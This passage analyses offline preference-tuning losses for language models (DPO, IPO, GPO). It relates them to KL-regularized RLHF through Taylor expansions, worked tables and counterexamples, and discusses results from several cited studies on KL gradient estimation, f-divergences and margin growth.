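The linear term needs a measure of preference. Let q(y) be the probability that y beats a random response from π_ref, and let W be the average of q over the policy's responses, which is its win rate against π_ref. The reference policy's own win rate is ½. For a pair (y₁, y₂) in which raters prefer y₁ with probability p₁₂, the average margin is (2p₁₂ − 1)·[a(y₁) − a(y₂)]. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of both factors, so both halves of the difference contribute equally, and averaging over pairs gives exactly

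E[ρ] = 4E₀[a(q − ½)].

The win rate satisfies W − ½ = E₀[e^a(q − ½)]. Replacing e^a with 1 + a and using E₀[q] = ½ leaves E₀[a(q − ½)], so

E[ρ] ≈ 4(W − ½).

Substituting both approximations into the second-order expansion of the loss gives

E[f(βρ)] ≈ f(0) − 4|f′(0)|β·[(W − ½) − (κβ/2)·KL(π_θ, π_ref)].

Near the reference, an offline loss on pairs from π_ref therefore approximately maximizes

W − (κβ/2)·KL(π_θ, π_ref),

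provided that preferences are near even. The curvature of the loss determines the exchange rate between win rate and KL divergence.

How close q must be to ½ depends on β. Replacing E[ρ] by 4(W − ½) drops a term in a²(q − ½), which is of the same order in a as the KL divergence. If every q lies within ε of ½, the dropped term can be as large as 2ε/(κβ) times the KL term. For DPO with ε = 0.01, this is 40% at β = 0.1 and 4% at β = 1.

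The best policy is less sensitive than this suggests. The expanded loss is an IPO loss with coefficient κβ, and multiplying out its square with the exact formula for E[ρ] shows that it is lowest when

a(y) = 2q(y)/(κβ) + constant.

The same policy exactly maximizes W − (κβ/2)·KL, by the closed-form solution of the RLHF objective with q as the reward. If the policy can represent any distribution, the two objectives have the same optimum even though their values can differ at intermediate policies. The parabola must approximate f well at that optimum, and whether it does depends on the scaled margins, not the log ratios themselves.

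### Checks against IPO and RLHF

The first check is IPO, which Azar and colleagues designed to maximize the win rate against μ, minus τ·KL(π_θ, π_ref). In GPO's notation, IPO has κ = 1 and β = 2τ, so κβ/2 = τ and the formula reproduces their objective, including the coefficient. Because the squared loss equals its own quadratic expansion, the match at the optimum is exact for any preferences.

The check also reveals a second missing factor of 2 in GPO. The reward that minimizes the squared loss is 2p(y ≻ μ) plus a constant, where p(y ≻ μ) is the probability that y beats a draw from μ. Tang and colleagues omit the 2, which would make the KL coefficient β instead of β/2. Suppose μ draws two responses equally often and raters prefer the first with probability p. The reward difference that minimizes the squared loss is 2p − 1. The first response beats a random draw with probability ¼ + p/2 and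 the second with probability ¼ + (1 − p)/2, so these probabilities differ by (2p − 1)/2, half the reward difference.

DPO provides a stricter test, because its derivation from RLHF fixes the coefficient in advance. Suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with small reward differences. Since the slope of σ at zero is ¼, the preference probability is about ½ + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/4, and averaging over the opponent gives

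W − ½ ≈ ¼(E[r] − E₀[r]),

where the first average is over the trained policy. The logistic loss has κ = ½, so the local objective is

W − (β/4)·KL ≈ ½ + ¼(E[r] − β·KL(π_θ, π_ref) − E₀[r]).

The constants don't affect training, so we can drop them. This leaves E[r] − β·KL, the RLHF objective with its original coefficient. Without the factor of 2 relating the squared penalty to the KL divergence, DPO would appear to apply only half of RLHF's penalty.

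The next table evaluates these approximations for a case with two responses, a uniform reference policy, and raters who prefer the first response 52% of the time. Each column describes the policy that exactly minimizes the DPO loss.

| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log odds of the first response | 0.0800 | 0.800 |
| Log odds predicted by the local formula | 0.0800 | 0.800 |
| ½E[ρ²] | 0.00160 | 0.160 |
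| 2KL(π_θ, π_ref) | 0.00160 | 0.148 |
| ¼E[ρ] | 0.00040 | 0.00400 |
| W − ½ | 0.00040 | 0.00380 |

Both columns have the same scaled margin, 0.080, so the parabola is equally accurate in both and predicts the optimum well. But the log odds are ten times larger when β = 0.1, and the squared penalty then exceeds twice the KL divergence by 8%, a gap that widens at larger margins.

### New pairs at every step

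If the policy generates new pairs at every step and raters label them, the gradient identity applies throughout training. The linear term has a similar form. Let q_π(y) be the probability that y beats a random response from the current policy. The steps that led to E[ρ] = 4E₀[a(q − ½)] also show that, with the sampled pairs and their labels held fixed, the average gradient of ρ is 4E[q_π(y)s(y)]. The gradient of the expanded loss is then

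−4|f′(0)|β·(E[q_π(y)s(y)] − (κβ/2)·∇KL(π_θ, π_ref)).

The first term in the bracket is the gradient of the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself. Each step therefore improves the policy against its current version, with a KL penalty of weight κβ/2, the same weight as in the local result.

For the squared loss this holds at any distance from π_ref, because nothing beyond the quadratic term exists to be dropped. The preferences need not be near even either. An online version of IPO is thus, in expectation, a policy-gradient method with a true KL penalty, and the equivalence covers every step as well as the final optimum. Its optimum differs from that of offline IPO, however. If the policy can represent any distribution, training comes to rest only where

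a(y) = 2q_π(y)/β + constant,

that is, where the policy is the best KL-regularized response to itself. Offline IPO instead optimizes against a fixed opponent, μ.

For the other losses, the equivalence holds only for small scaled margins, even with perfectly on-policy data, because new samples remove the mismatch between μ and π_θ but not the higher-order terms of f.

### One response at a time

Reinforcement learning for language models usually estimates the KL penalty from single responses. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, examine what happens when a program differentiates such an estimate directly. Both had worked on GPO. They compare three estimates, each computed from a response that the policy has generated:

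| Estimate | Average value | Average gradient, samples held fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a(y) | KL(π_θ, π_ref) | zero |
| a(y) + e^(−a(y)) − 1 | KL(π_θ, π_ref) | ∇KL(π_ref, π_θ) |
| ½a(y)² | differs from KL in general | ∇KL(π_θ, π_ref) |

The first two estimates have the right average but the wrong gradient. The gradient of the plain log ratio is only noise. The second estimate is popular because it has lower variance, but its gradient is that of the KL divergence with the two policies in reverse order. The squared estimate has the right gradient, although its average is wrong. At p = 0.75 in the two-response example, its average is 0.122, while the true KL divergence is 0.131, but both have a gradient of 0.206. There is no factor of 2 because each estimate contains one response.

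Tang and Munos explain the results by splitting the KL gradient into two parts. Automatic differentiation computes the change in the estimate with the samples held fixed, but misses the change in how often the policy produces each response. For the plain log ratio, the missing part is the entire gradient. For the squared estimate, the part with fixed samples already equals ∇KL. Adding the other part would give the gradient of the average of ½a(y)² rather than of the KL, repeating the mistake that Richter and colleagues warn about.

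They say the problem may affect open-source training projects including TRL and Open Instruct, as well as published pseudocode for the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO. In simulations with 100 possible responses, differentiating the plain log ratio let the KL divergence drift upwards. Differentiating the low-variance estimate reduced the divergence, but more slowly than the correct gradient did. When the simulations included a reward, training with the low-variance estimate converged to a different policy from the RLHF optimum.

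With language models, the effect depended on how far the policy was from its reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with a KL coefficient of 0.001. The gradients of the squared and low-variance estimates gave similar trade-offs between reward and KL divergence. They suspect that the policy stayed close enough to its reference for the two directions of KL to be nearly equal. The local expansion supports this, since both directions equal ½E₀[a²] to second order. In a second experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting far from it. The squared estimate's gradient reduced the KL divergence, while the low-variance estimate's gradient made little progress.

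They also found a problem specific to sequences. Many programs compute a KL loss for each token and add up the gradients, which ignores the effect of an early token on the KL terms of later ones. Correct whole-sequence gradients reduced the divergence faster in the imitation experiment. The margin in an offline preference loss uses the log probability of the whole response, so squaring it includes the products between different tokens. The squared penalty therefore avoids this problem if the responses are on-policy.

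### Other losses and other divergences

The squared loss isn't the only one whose on-policy gradient is that of a divergence. Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, prove that the same construction works for all f-divergences, a family that includes both directions of KL. An f-divergence between the policy and a target π* has the form

D_g(π_θ, π*) = E[g(π_θ(y)/π*(y))],

where the average is over π* and g is a convex function with g(1) = 0. (The usual letter is f, but f already stands for the preference loss.) Let Δ(y) = log π_θ(y) − log π*(y). The matching loss is

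L(Δ) = ∫₀^Δ [g′(e^t) − g′(1)] dt.

The proof resembles the one for KL. The gradient of the divergence is the policy's average of g′(e^Δ)·s(y), and subtracting g′(1) changes nothing because s averages to zero. What remains is L′(Δ)·s(y), the gradient of the loss with the samples held fixed. The correspondence also runs backwards: every smooth, strictly convex loss on Δ that is lowest at zero has the on-policy gradient of some f-divergence, up to scale. Four examples, with each divergence scaled so that the loss has curvature 1 at zero:

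| Divergence | L(Δ) | L(−3) | L(3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL(π_θ, π*) | ½Δ² | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| KL(π*, π_θ) | e^(−Δ) + Δ − 1 | 16.1 | 2.0 |
| Hellinger | 4e^(−Δ/2) + 2Δ − 4 | 7.9 | 2.9 |
| Pearson χ² | e^Δ − Δ − 1 | 2.0 | 16.1 |

A negative Δ means the policy produces a response too rarely. The second loss penalizes this heavily, so training favours policies that cover everything the target covers. The Pearson loss penalizes missing responses less and overproduction more. With π_ref as the target, the second loss is also the low-variance estimate that Tang and Munos studied, which explains why its gradient is that of the reversed KL. Since all four losses are approximately ½Δ² near zero, the choice between them matters only when the policy is some distance from the target.

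This table does not apply to DPO's logistic loss. Fawkes and Hartford's losses match a policy to a known target, one response at a time. To tune a language model, Fawkes and Hartford use the optimal RLHF policy as the target, which requires a numerical reward for each response and an estimate of the normalizing constant Z. The loss is zero when the policy equals the target, so if the policy can reach the target, the optimum is the same for any response distribution that covers the target.

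In a preference loss, information about the target comes only from raters' choices between two responses, not from a numerical reward. The loss is not lowest at zero margin, and if raters disagree, no policy minimizes it on every record. The optimum can also depend on the sampling distribution, as it does for IPO.

Even without preferences, the correspondence doesn't carry over to pairs in general. Suppose raters split evenly on every pair, so that the loss reduces to a symmetric penalty h(ρ). For on-policy pairs its gradient is

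2E[h′(a(y₁) − a(y₂))·s(y₁)].

For the penalty's gradient to be that of an f-divergence from π_ref, the weight on s(y₁), averaged over y₂, must depend on a(y₁) alone, apart from a constant. If h is quadratic, h′ is linear, so averaging over y₂ only subtracts a constant, which is the KL divergence. For other choices of h, the averaged weight depends on the whole distribution of log ratios. The quadratic term in GPO's expansion therefore has an exact on-policy counterpart in KL, but the higher-order terms generally have no counterpart among the f-divergences.

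Fawkes and Hartford first tested their losses on a grid with a high-reward region in each of its four corners. Policies trained with the losses for KL(π*, π_θ) and the Hellinger divergence found all four regions, and did so faster than with the squared loss. The policy trained with the Pearson loss got stuck on the first region it found.

In their language-model experiment, Fawkes and Hartford deliberately trained on responses from a version of the policy 50 training steps old. They used Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, with two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, whose answers were checked automatically. Each configuration ran for 300 steps with three random seeds. The KL and Pearson losses produced the expected trade-off between reward and the variety of the policy's responses, without clipping or importance weights to correct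 for the delay. The comparison method, an optimized version of PPO, gave inconsistent results across model families, which they attribute to its instability on off-policy data. They found that standard GRPO could not train at all with this delay.

To avoid numerical overflow in this experiment, Fawkes and Hartford replaced L(Δ) with L(βΔ)/β, which puts β inside the loss as in f(βρ). This only rescales the squared loss, but it changes the divergence for KL(π*, π_θ), so that name is no longer exact. The on-policy gradient is now that of a divergence in the family between the two directions of KL, and this divergence gets closer to KL(π_θ, π*) as β gets smaller. The modified losses still differ from one another where Δ is of order 1/β.

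## Exact calculations at large margins

IPO's squared loss is its own second-order expansion, so the parabola describes it at every margin. For DPO's logistic loss, the parabola is only the start of an infinite series:

log(1 + e^(−z)) = log 2 − z/2 + z²/8 − z⁴/192 + z⁶/2880 − …

The series has no cubic term. Factoring e^(−z/2) out of 1 + e^(−z) turns the loss into −z/2 + log(e^(z/2) + e^(−z/2)), and the logarithm has the same value at z and −z, so it contributes only even powers. The parabola's leading error term is therefore z⁴/192. At z = 1, the error is 0.005, or 1.6% of the loss.

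The Taylor series of the logistic loss around z = 0 converges for |z| < π and diverges for |z| > π, so adding terms does not help at larger margins. A power series converges as far as the nearest singularity, real or complex, and the nearest singularities of the logistic loss are at z = ±iπ, where 1 + e^(−z) = 0. At z = 4 the true loss is 0.018, but stopping after the z², z⁴, z⁶ and z⁸ terms gives 0.69, −0.64, 0.78 and −0.94.

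| z | Exact loss | Parabola | Exact slope | Slope of parabola | Exact curvature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | −0.500 | −0.500 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.318 | −0.269 | −0.250 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.193 | −0.119 | 0 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.693 | −0.018 | 0.500 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 2.193 | −0.0025 | 1.000 | 0.0025 |

The parabola has a curvature of 0.25 everywhere, while the curvature of the actual loss has fallen by more than half at z = 2 and by 99% at z = 6. The slopes matter more for training, because beyond z = 2 the parabola would push the margin back down, while the actual loss still pushes it up, though ever more weakly.

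### Where the optimum lies

If raters prefer one of two responses with probability p, the best scaled margin is the log odds of p under DPO and 2(2p − 1) under the expansion. The last column uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the expansion's margin back into a preference probability.

| p | Exact optimum of z | Optimum of the expansion | Preference the expansion represents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
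| 0.6 | 0.405 | 0.400 | 59.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.847 | 0.800 | 69.0% |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.60 | 83.2% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.96 | 87.7% |
| 1 | infinite | 2 | 88.1% |

The parabola approximates the DPO loss well for preferences up to about 70%, but it can't represent a preference stronger than 88%. At p = 0.96 the exact optimum reaches π, the radius of convergence. For stronger preferences the Taylor series diverges at the optimum, so adding more terms doesn't help.

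The other losses depart from their parabolas in different ways:

- The exponential loss has its exact optimum at half the log odds, which is 1.10 for p = 0.9, against 0.8 from the expansion. Its series converges everywhere, but the cubic term, −z³/6, makes the parabola poor early on.
- The Savage loss has the same radius of convergence as the logistic loss, but its series does have a cubic term, z³/48.
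- The truncated quadratic loss stays at zero beyond z = 1, while its parabola rises.
- The hinge loss has its optimum at exactly z = 1 for every p between ½ and 1. A 51% preference and a 99% preference therefore get the same margin.

### Losses that keep pushing and losses that stop

Tang and colleagues group the six losses by their behavior at very large margins. For the logistic, exponential and Savage losses, the slope f′ stays negative, so the margin keeps growing, but the gradient vanishes, and they conclude that regularization still applies. For the hinge, truncated quadratic and squared losses, f′ becomes zero or positive, so the margin stops growing or shrinks. They describe this as stronger regularization at a fixed β.

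A vanishing gradient restrains the policy only because training ends. To see how much, take a single pair with unanimous raters and treat its margin ρ as the only parameter. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the logistic loss moves ρ at the rate βσ(−βρ). Solving this equation gives

z + e^z = 1 + β²t,

where t is training time, the number of steps multiplied by the step size. For large t the scaled margin grows roughly like log(β²t). With β = 1 it reaches 2 at t = 8.4, 4 at t = 58 and 6 at t = 408, so each further increase of 2 takes about seven times as long as the one before. It never stops. Under the squared loss, by contrast, the margin approaches 1/β and stays there.

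When raters are unanimous, DPO has no finite optimum for any value of β, but a larger β does hold the policy closer to its reference for a given amount of training. At t = 10,000, the formula gives a margin ρ of 1.4 with β = 10, 9.2 with β = 1 and 46 with β = 0.1. This effect fits Tang and colleagues' advice to use a higher β for DPO than for IPO.

### Unanimous preferences

Azar and colleagues trace this weakness partly to the objective behind DPO. They consider a family of objectives of the form

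E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − τ·KL(π_θ, π_ref),

where the policy generates y, μ supplies y′, and Ψ is a non-decreasing function. Under the Bradley–Terry model, RLHF and DPO correspond to setting Ψ to the log odds, with τ equal to the β of DPO. This function rewards a rise in preference from 99% to 99.9% as much as a rise from 50% to 91%, since both add 2.31 to the log odds. It grows without limit as preferences approach certainty, so the KL penalty has less and less effect, whatever the value of τ.

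IPO sets Ψ(p) = p, which cannot exceed one, so the log ratios of any two responses differ by at most 1/τ at the optimum, even if raters are unanimous.

Small samples often hide disagreement among raters. A response that they prefer 80% of the time still wins five comparisons out of five with probability 0.33. In a dataset with one label per pair, every preference looks deterministic. Tang and colleagues argue that DPO behaves reasonably in practice because preferences are almost never deterministic. This is true of the population of raters, but not of the finite sample that DPO trains on. DPO is protected on that sample because one set of parameters has to fit many pairs at once and because developers stop training early.

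Fitting the reward model in RLHF has the same infinite optimum. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is more robust than DPO because developers regularize the reward model, which then underfits and returns finite rewards. If the fitted reward difference is 3, for example, the best policy has a margin of 3/β. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model to underfit.

### Three responses

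A problem with three responses shows how much the exact losses can differ from their expansions. Azar and colleagues introduced it as a bandit, a single-step decision problem, and Tang and colleagues repeated it for all six losses. The reference policy gives each response probability ⅓. The dataset contains three pairs in equal proportion: y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, and y₁ beats y₃.

By symmetry, the log ratios of neighbouring responses differ by the same amount, δ. Two pairs then have margin δ and the third has margin 2δ. With β = 1, IPO minimizes

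2(δ − 1)² + (2δ − 1)²,

which is lowest at δ = ⅔. No pair reaches the target of 1, because the margins have to add up: two of them stop at 0.67 and the third overshoots to 1.33. The three probabilities are proportional to e^(2/3), 1 and e^(−2/3), so y₁ gets 0.56.

For DPO, the expansion is an IPO loss with half the coefficient, which doubles the optimal δ to 4/3 and gives y₁ a probability of 0.75. The actual logistic loss has no minimum because increasing δ always lowers the loss on all three pairs, so minimizing it drives the probability of y₁ towards 1.

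The next table compares the probability of y₁ at the expansion's optimum with its probability after gradient descent on the actual loss, starting from the reference policy.

| Loss | Expansion | Actual loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared (IPO) | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Truncated quadratic | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Exponential | 0.56 | 1 |
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.75 | 1 |
| Savage | 0.75 | 1 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | no optimum | 0.67 |

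These calculations agree with Tang and colleagues' experiment, in which the logistic, exponential and Savage losses converged to always choosing y₁ and the other three stayed closer to the reference. The squared, truncated quadratic and exponential losses have the same κ and therefore the same expansion, but they end at 0.56, 0.67 and 1 only because their tails differ.

The values of 0.67 depend on where training starts. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses are zero for all δ ≥ 1, and gradient descent stops at the edge of this flat region because it starts from the reference policy. If something else moved the policy further out, such as a large step or an update for another prompt with shared parameters, only the squared loss would bring it back.

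The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* concludes from the original bandit experiment that DPO is prone to overfitting and that IPO can avoid it. How well IPO avoids it depends on β. With β = 0.1, the best δ is 6.67 and IPO gives y₁ a probability of 0.9987, which is almost as deterministic as DPO. Setting τ = 1 in Azar and colleagues' form of the loss is the same as setting β = 2, which gives y₁ a probability of 0.45.

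Disagreement among raters narrows the gap between the losses' optima. If raters choose the favored response in each pair only 90% of the time, the exact logistic loss with β = 1 has a finite optimum that gives y₁ a probability of 0.81. Its Taylor expansion gives 0.68, and IPO gives 0.52. Tang and colleagues' view that DPO is well behaved under mixed preferences therefore holds here, as long as the data contain enough labels for the disagreement to appear.

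### Two kinds of smallness

Two approximations connect an offline loss to the KL penalty. The first replaces the loss with its second-order Taylor expansion, which requires the scaled margins βρ to be small. The second replaces the squared penalty, on pairs from π_ref, with twice the KL divergence, which requires the unscaled log ratios to be small.

With a typical β, the parabola can be accurate even when the policy is far from its reference. Suppose β = 0.1 and raters prefer one of two responses 70% of the time. The best scaled margin is 0.85, where the parabola gives 0.359 and the exact loss is 0.357. The unscaled margin is 8.5, so training multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the other by about 4,800. If the reference policy gave them equal probability, the trained policy chooses the preferred one with probability 0.9998.

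In this example there are two responses, the reference policy is uniform, and the trained policy has log odds θ. The squared penalty ½E[ρ²] over pairs from π_ref is θ²/4, and the KL divergence is log 2 minus the trained policy's entropy. The last column compares the gradients of the two penalties with respect to θ.

| π_θ(y_w) | ½E[ρ²] under π_ref | KL(π_θ, π_ref) | Ratio | Ratio of gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
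| 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.020 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.302 | 0.131 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.21 | 0.368 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| 0.99 | 5.28 | 0.637 | 8.3 | 50.5 |
| 0.9998 | 17.9 | 0.691 | 26 | 2,400 |

The KL divergence is at most log 2 here, its value for a policy that always gives the same response, whereas the squared penalty has no upper limit. As the policy approaches certainty, the KL gradient vanishes while the gradient of the squared penalty keeps growing.

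In this small example, the mismatch affects the speed of training more than its result. The reward gradient in RLHF vanishes at the same rate as the KL gradient, so the point where they balance doesn't move. A language model uses the same parameters for many prompts, and prompts with larger gradients have more influence on those parameters, so the mismatch can also change the final policy.

The squared penalty can be smaller than the KL divergence. Suppose there are two possible responses, and training raises the probability of one from 0.01 under the reference policy to 0.5. The KL divergence is 1.61, but the squared penalty is only 0.21 because 2% of pairs drawn from π_ref contain both responses. The ratio of the squared penalty to the KL divergence is 0.13 instead of 2. The extreme case is a response that never appears in the data.

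The KL match can also hold while the parabola fails. With β = 10 and a margin of 0.3 between two responses that were equally likely at first, the squared penalty is within about 1% of twice the KL divergence. But the scaled margin is 3, where the parabola gives 0.318 and the actual loss is 0.049.

A small β is therefore not enough to justify the loss expansion for a whole training run. Pan and colleagues assume β is small to justify expanding the DPO gradient, which is reasonable as long as the log ratios stay bounded. But if the policy is free to fit the data, a smaller β only makes the final margin larger and leaves z unchanged. Pan and colleagues trained with β = 0.1 for two epochs and do not report how large z became. Their KL term is better justified, because the policy generates the rejected responses itself and the match with KL doesn't require small log ratios.

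### Margins in actual training runs

In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) tracked log probabilities through a long DPO run. They trained GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The first three columns of numbers are their averages over the 100 pairs. The fourth is the growth of the average margin ρ after the first epoch, which equals the growth of the gap because the reference policy is fixed.

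| Epoch | log π_θ(y_w) | log π_θ(y_l) | Gap | Growth of ρ since epoch 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 | – |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 | 42.3 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 | 116.9 |

The gap of 11.7 after one epoch includes whatever gap the reference model already had, so it is not itself a margin. Sasaki and Sato do not state β for this run. With β = 0.1, the average scaled margin would have grown by 4.2 by epoch 100 and by 11.7 by epoch 1,000, both beyond the radius of convergence. With β = 0.03, the figures would be 1.3 and 3.5. The small-log-ratio condition fails regardless of β, because between the first epoch and the last the preferred responses lost 61 units of log probability on average and the rejected ones lost 178.

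A thousand passes over 100 pairs is far more than developers normally use. For larger models, Sasaki and Sato report a different quantity that still limits how small the margins could have been. They summed each pair's weight in the DPO gradient, σ(−z), over training and measured the share of the total that came from the top tenth of pairs. This share would be 10% if all pairs had equal weight.

| Model | Data (1,000 pairs) | Share of top tenth, by epoch |
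| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | HH-RLHF | 11% (1), 29% (100), 40% (1,000) |
| GPT-2 Medium | HH-RLHF | 11% (1), 32% (100), 44% (1,000) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | 12% (1), 42% (2), 52% (3) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | 11% (1), 40% (2), 44% (3) |

If every scaled margin is between −1 and 1, every weight is between 0.27 and 0.73, and the top tenth can hold at most 23% of the total. For margins between −2 and 2, the limit is 45%. The top tenth's share exceeded 23% in both larger models by the second epoch and 45% in Llama by the third. Some scaled margins in the Llama run were therefore outside the range from −2 to 2, whatever β was. These runs used only 1,000 pairs, and margins might grow more slowly per epoch with a larger dataset.

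### Late training as maximum-margin classification

Sasaki and Sato set out to explain why DPO changes relatively few parameters, and their analysis also describes what happens after the parabola has failed. They use a Taylor expansion too, but they apply it to the model and keep the exact logistic loss. Near the starting parameters, the scaled margin of pair i is approximately

z_i ≈ ⟨Φ_i, Δθ⟩,

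where Δθ is the change in the parameters and Φ_i is β times the difference between the gradients of log π_θ(y_w) and log π_θ(y_l) at the start. This is the tangent-space, or neural tangent kernel, approximation. It turns DPO into ordinary logistic regression with Φ_i as the features of each pair.

They then assume the data are separable, meaning some parameter change Δθ gives every pair a positive margin. This assumption is easy to satisfy when the model has millions of parameters and the dataset has a few hundred pairs. If the vectors Φ_i are linearly independent, some Δθ can produce any set of margins, including margins that fit wrong labels.

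When the data are separable, Δθ divided by its length converges, as training time goes to infinity, to the direction that maximizes the smallest margin in the dataset. Sasaki and Sato take this result on logistic regression from Soudry and colleagues (2018). A support vector machine, the classifier that the hinge loss comes from, finds the same direction. The length of Δθ keeps growing because moving further along a separating direction always lowers the loss. Tang and colleagues similarly say that the logistic loss leads to a decision boundary similar to the hinge loss's but pushes predictions toward infinity.

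The limiting direction is a weighted sum of the Φ_i of a few "support pairs", the ones with the smallest margin. The other pairs don't contribute to it because their weights σ(−z) shrink much faster. In the runs on 100 pairs, Sasaki and Sato estimate at most 14 support pairs for GPT-2 Small and 11 for GPT-2 Medium.

Under the parabola, a pair with z above 2 pulls the policy back towards the reference, whereas under the actual loss it hardly affects training. β also plays a different role under the actual loss. It multiplies every Φ_i by the same number, which leaves the maximum-margin direction unchanged, so on separable data it affects how fast the policy moves late in training but not its eventual direction. In the same approximation, with linearly independent Φ_i, IPO stops at the smallest parameter change that gives every pair a scaled margin of 1, and the length of that change is proportional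 to 1/β.

The theorem applies to the linearized model, and Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that the linearization may not hold throughout the training of a large model. In the longest GPT-2 run, the average margin changed by more than 100, which is good reason to doubt that the linearization holds there. The concentration of weight on a few pairs is consistent with the theorem, but it doesn't confirm the maximum-margin direction, because σ(−z) shrinks for well-fitted pairs in any model trained with the logistic loss, linear or not.

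## Counterexamples and theorems for off-policy data

A response that never appears in the data has no effect on the squared penalty, however much probability the policy gives it. Suppose there are three possible responses and μ covers only the first two:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy π_ref(y) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Trained policy π_θ(y) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Log ratio a(y) | −2.20 | −2.20 | 2.20 |

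Every pair in the dataset has a margin of zero, so the μ-weighted squared loss is exactly zero. The KL divergence is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76. It can rise to log 10 ≈ 2.30 if y₃ takes all the probability. In general, its upper limit is −log π_ref(y) for the least likely response outside the data. A language model may give a long response a log probability of −200, so the KL divergence could reach 200 without any penalty.

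The probabilities of both covered responses have fallen from 0.45 to 0.05, which again contradicts Tang and colleagues' claim that a zero penalty implies π_θ = π_ref on the support of μ. When a dataset contains a single pair per prompt, as many do, the penalty constrains only one number per prompt.

The rest of the offline loss doesn't help, because it also depends only on margins. Tang and colleagues' equivalence theorem still holds here, but it isn't very informative, because the reward of y₃ never enters the reward-model loss. A minimizer of that loss can therefore give y₃ any reward, and the trained policy above is optimal for RLHF if that reward happens to exceed the other two by 4.39β.

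A little coverage makes the penalty positive but may leave it small. If μ gives y₃ probability m and splits the rest evenly, the penalty is 19.3·m(1 − m):

| μ(y₃) | ½E_μ[ρ²] | 2KL(π_θ, π_ref) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 3.52 |
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 3.52 |
| 0.10 (as in π_ref) | 1.74 | 3.52 |
| 0.50 | 4.83 | 3.52 |

### A local minimum far from the reference

Tang and colleagues constructed a different counterexample, in which responses are points on a line. Their reference policy is a mixture of three Gaussians centred at −0.8, 0 and 0.8, with weights 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, each with standard deviation 0.1. The sampling distribution μ is an equally weighted mixture of three narrower Gaussians, each with standard deviation 0.05 and a centre chosen at random between −1 and 1. The trained policy is the reference policy shifted by c, its only parameter. They estimated both penalties from 2,000 samples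 for values of c between −1 and 1.

Both penalties are zero at c = 0, but the squared penalty also has local minima far from that point. A policy that starts near one of these minima and descends the squared penalty may therefore never return to π_ref, and its KL divergence may not fall. Tang and colleagues report that such cases are easy to construct, requiring at most five simulations.

A simplified version shows where the extra minima come from. Keep their reference policy, but let μ have just two centres, at 0 and 0.8:

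| Shift c | ½E_μ[ρ²] | KL(π_θ, π_ref) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | about 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 9.6 |

At c = 0.8, two peaks of the shifted policy land on two peaks of the reference policy, where μ has its samples. The log ratios there are nearly equal, and moving c slightly in either direction increases the penalty. The third peak has moved to 1.6, where π_ref has almost no probability and μ has no samples. This third peak accounts for nearly all of the KL divergence.

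The counterexample refutes the claim that descending the squared penalty always reduces the KL divergence. It doesn't establish how often descent fails to do so in language models, which have billions of parameters and don't shift their whole distribution along a line. The example also leaves out the preference term, and the penalty would have to rise before training that starts at c = 0 could reach the other minimum.

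### When both responses lose probability

The log ratios of a pair can be written as a common shift plus or minus half the margin:

a(y_w) = m + ρ/2 and a(y_l) = m − ρ/2.

The offline loss depends on ρ but not on m. In Sasaki and Sato's longest GPT-2 run, the average margin grew by 117 after the first epoch while m fell by about 120. The squared penalty reflects only the change in the margin.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a drop in the probability of preferred responses "likelihood displacement". A single gradient step on the DPO loss can cause it, according to the summary of that line of work in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025).

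The condition for this follows from the gradients. Write s_w and s_l for the gradients of the two log probabilities. A small step of size η that increases the margin changes log π_θ(y) by

η·⟨s(y), s_w − s_l⟩.

Both responses therefore lose probability if

‖s_w‖² < ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ < ‖s_l‖².

This requires the two gradients to overlap heavily, which is more likely when the responses resemble each other.

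For example, suppose a policy has one parameter θ, starts at the uniform distribution (θ = 0), and gives y_w, y_l and an uncovered response y₃ probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^(−2θ) and e^(3θ). The margin is θ, so training increases θ. If raters choose y_w 60% of the time and β = 1, DPO has its minimum at θ = log 1.5, where the probabilities are 0.149, 0.099 and 0.752. Both responses in the data have lost more than half their probability, and most of the probability is now on y₃, which no rater has seen. With μ split evenly between y_w and y_l, the squared penalty is 0.041, while twice the KL divergence is 0.744.

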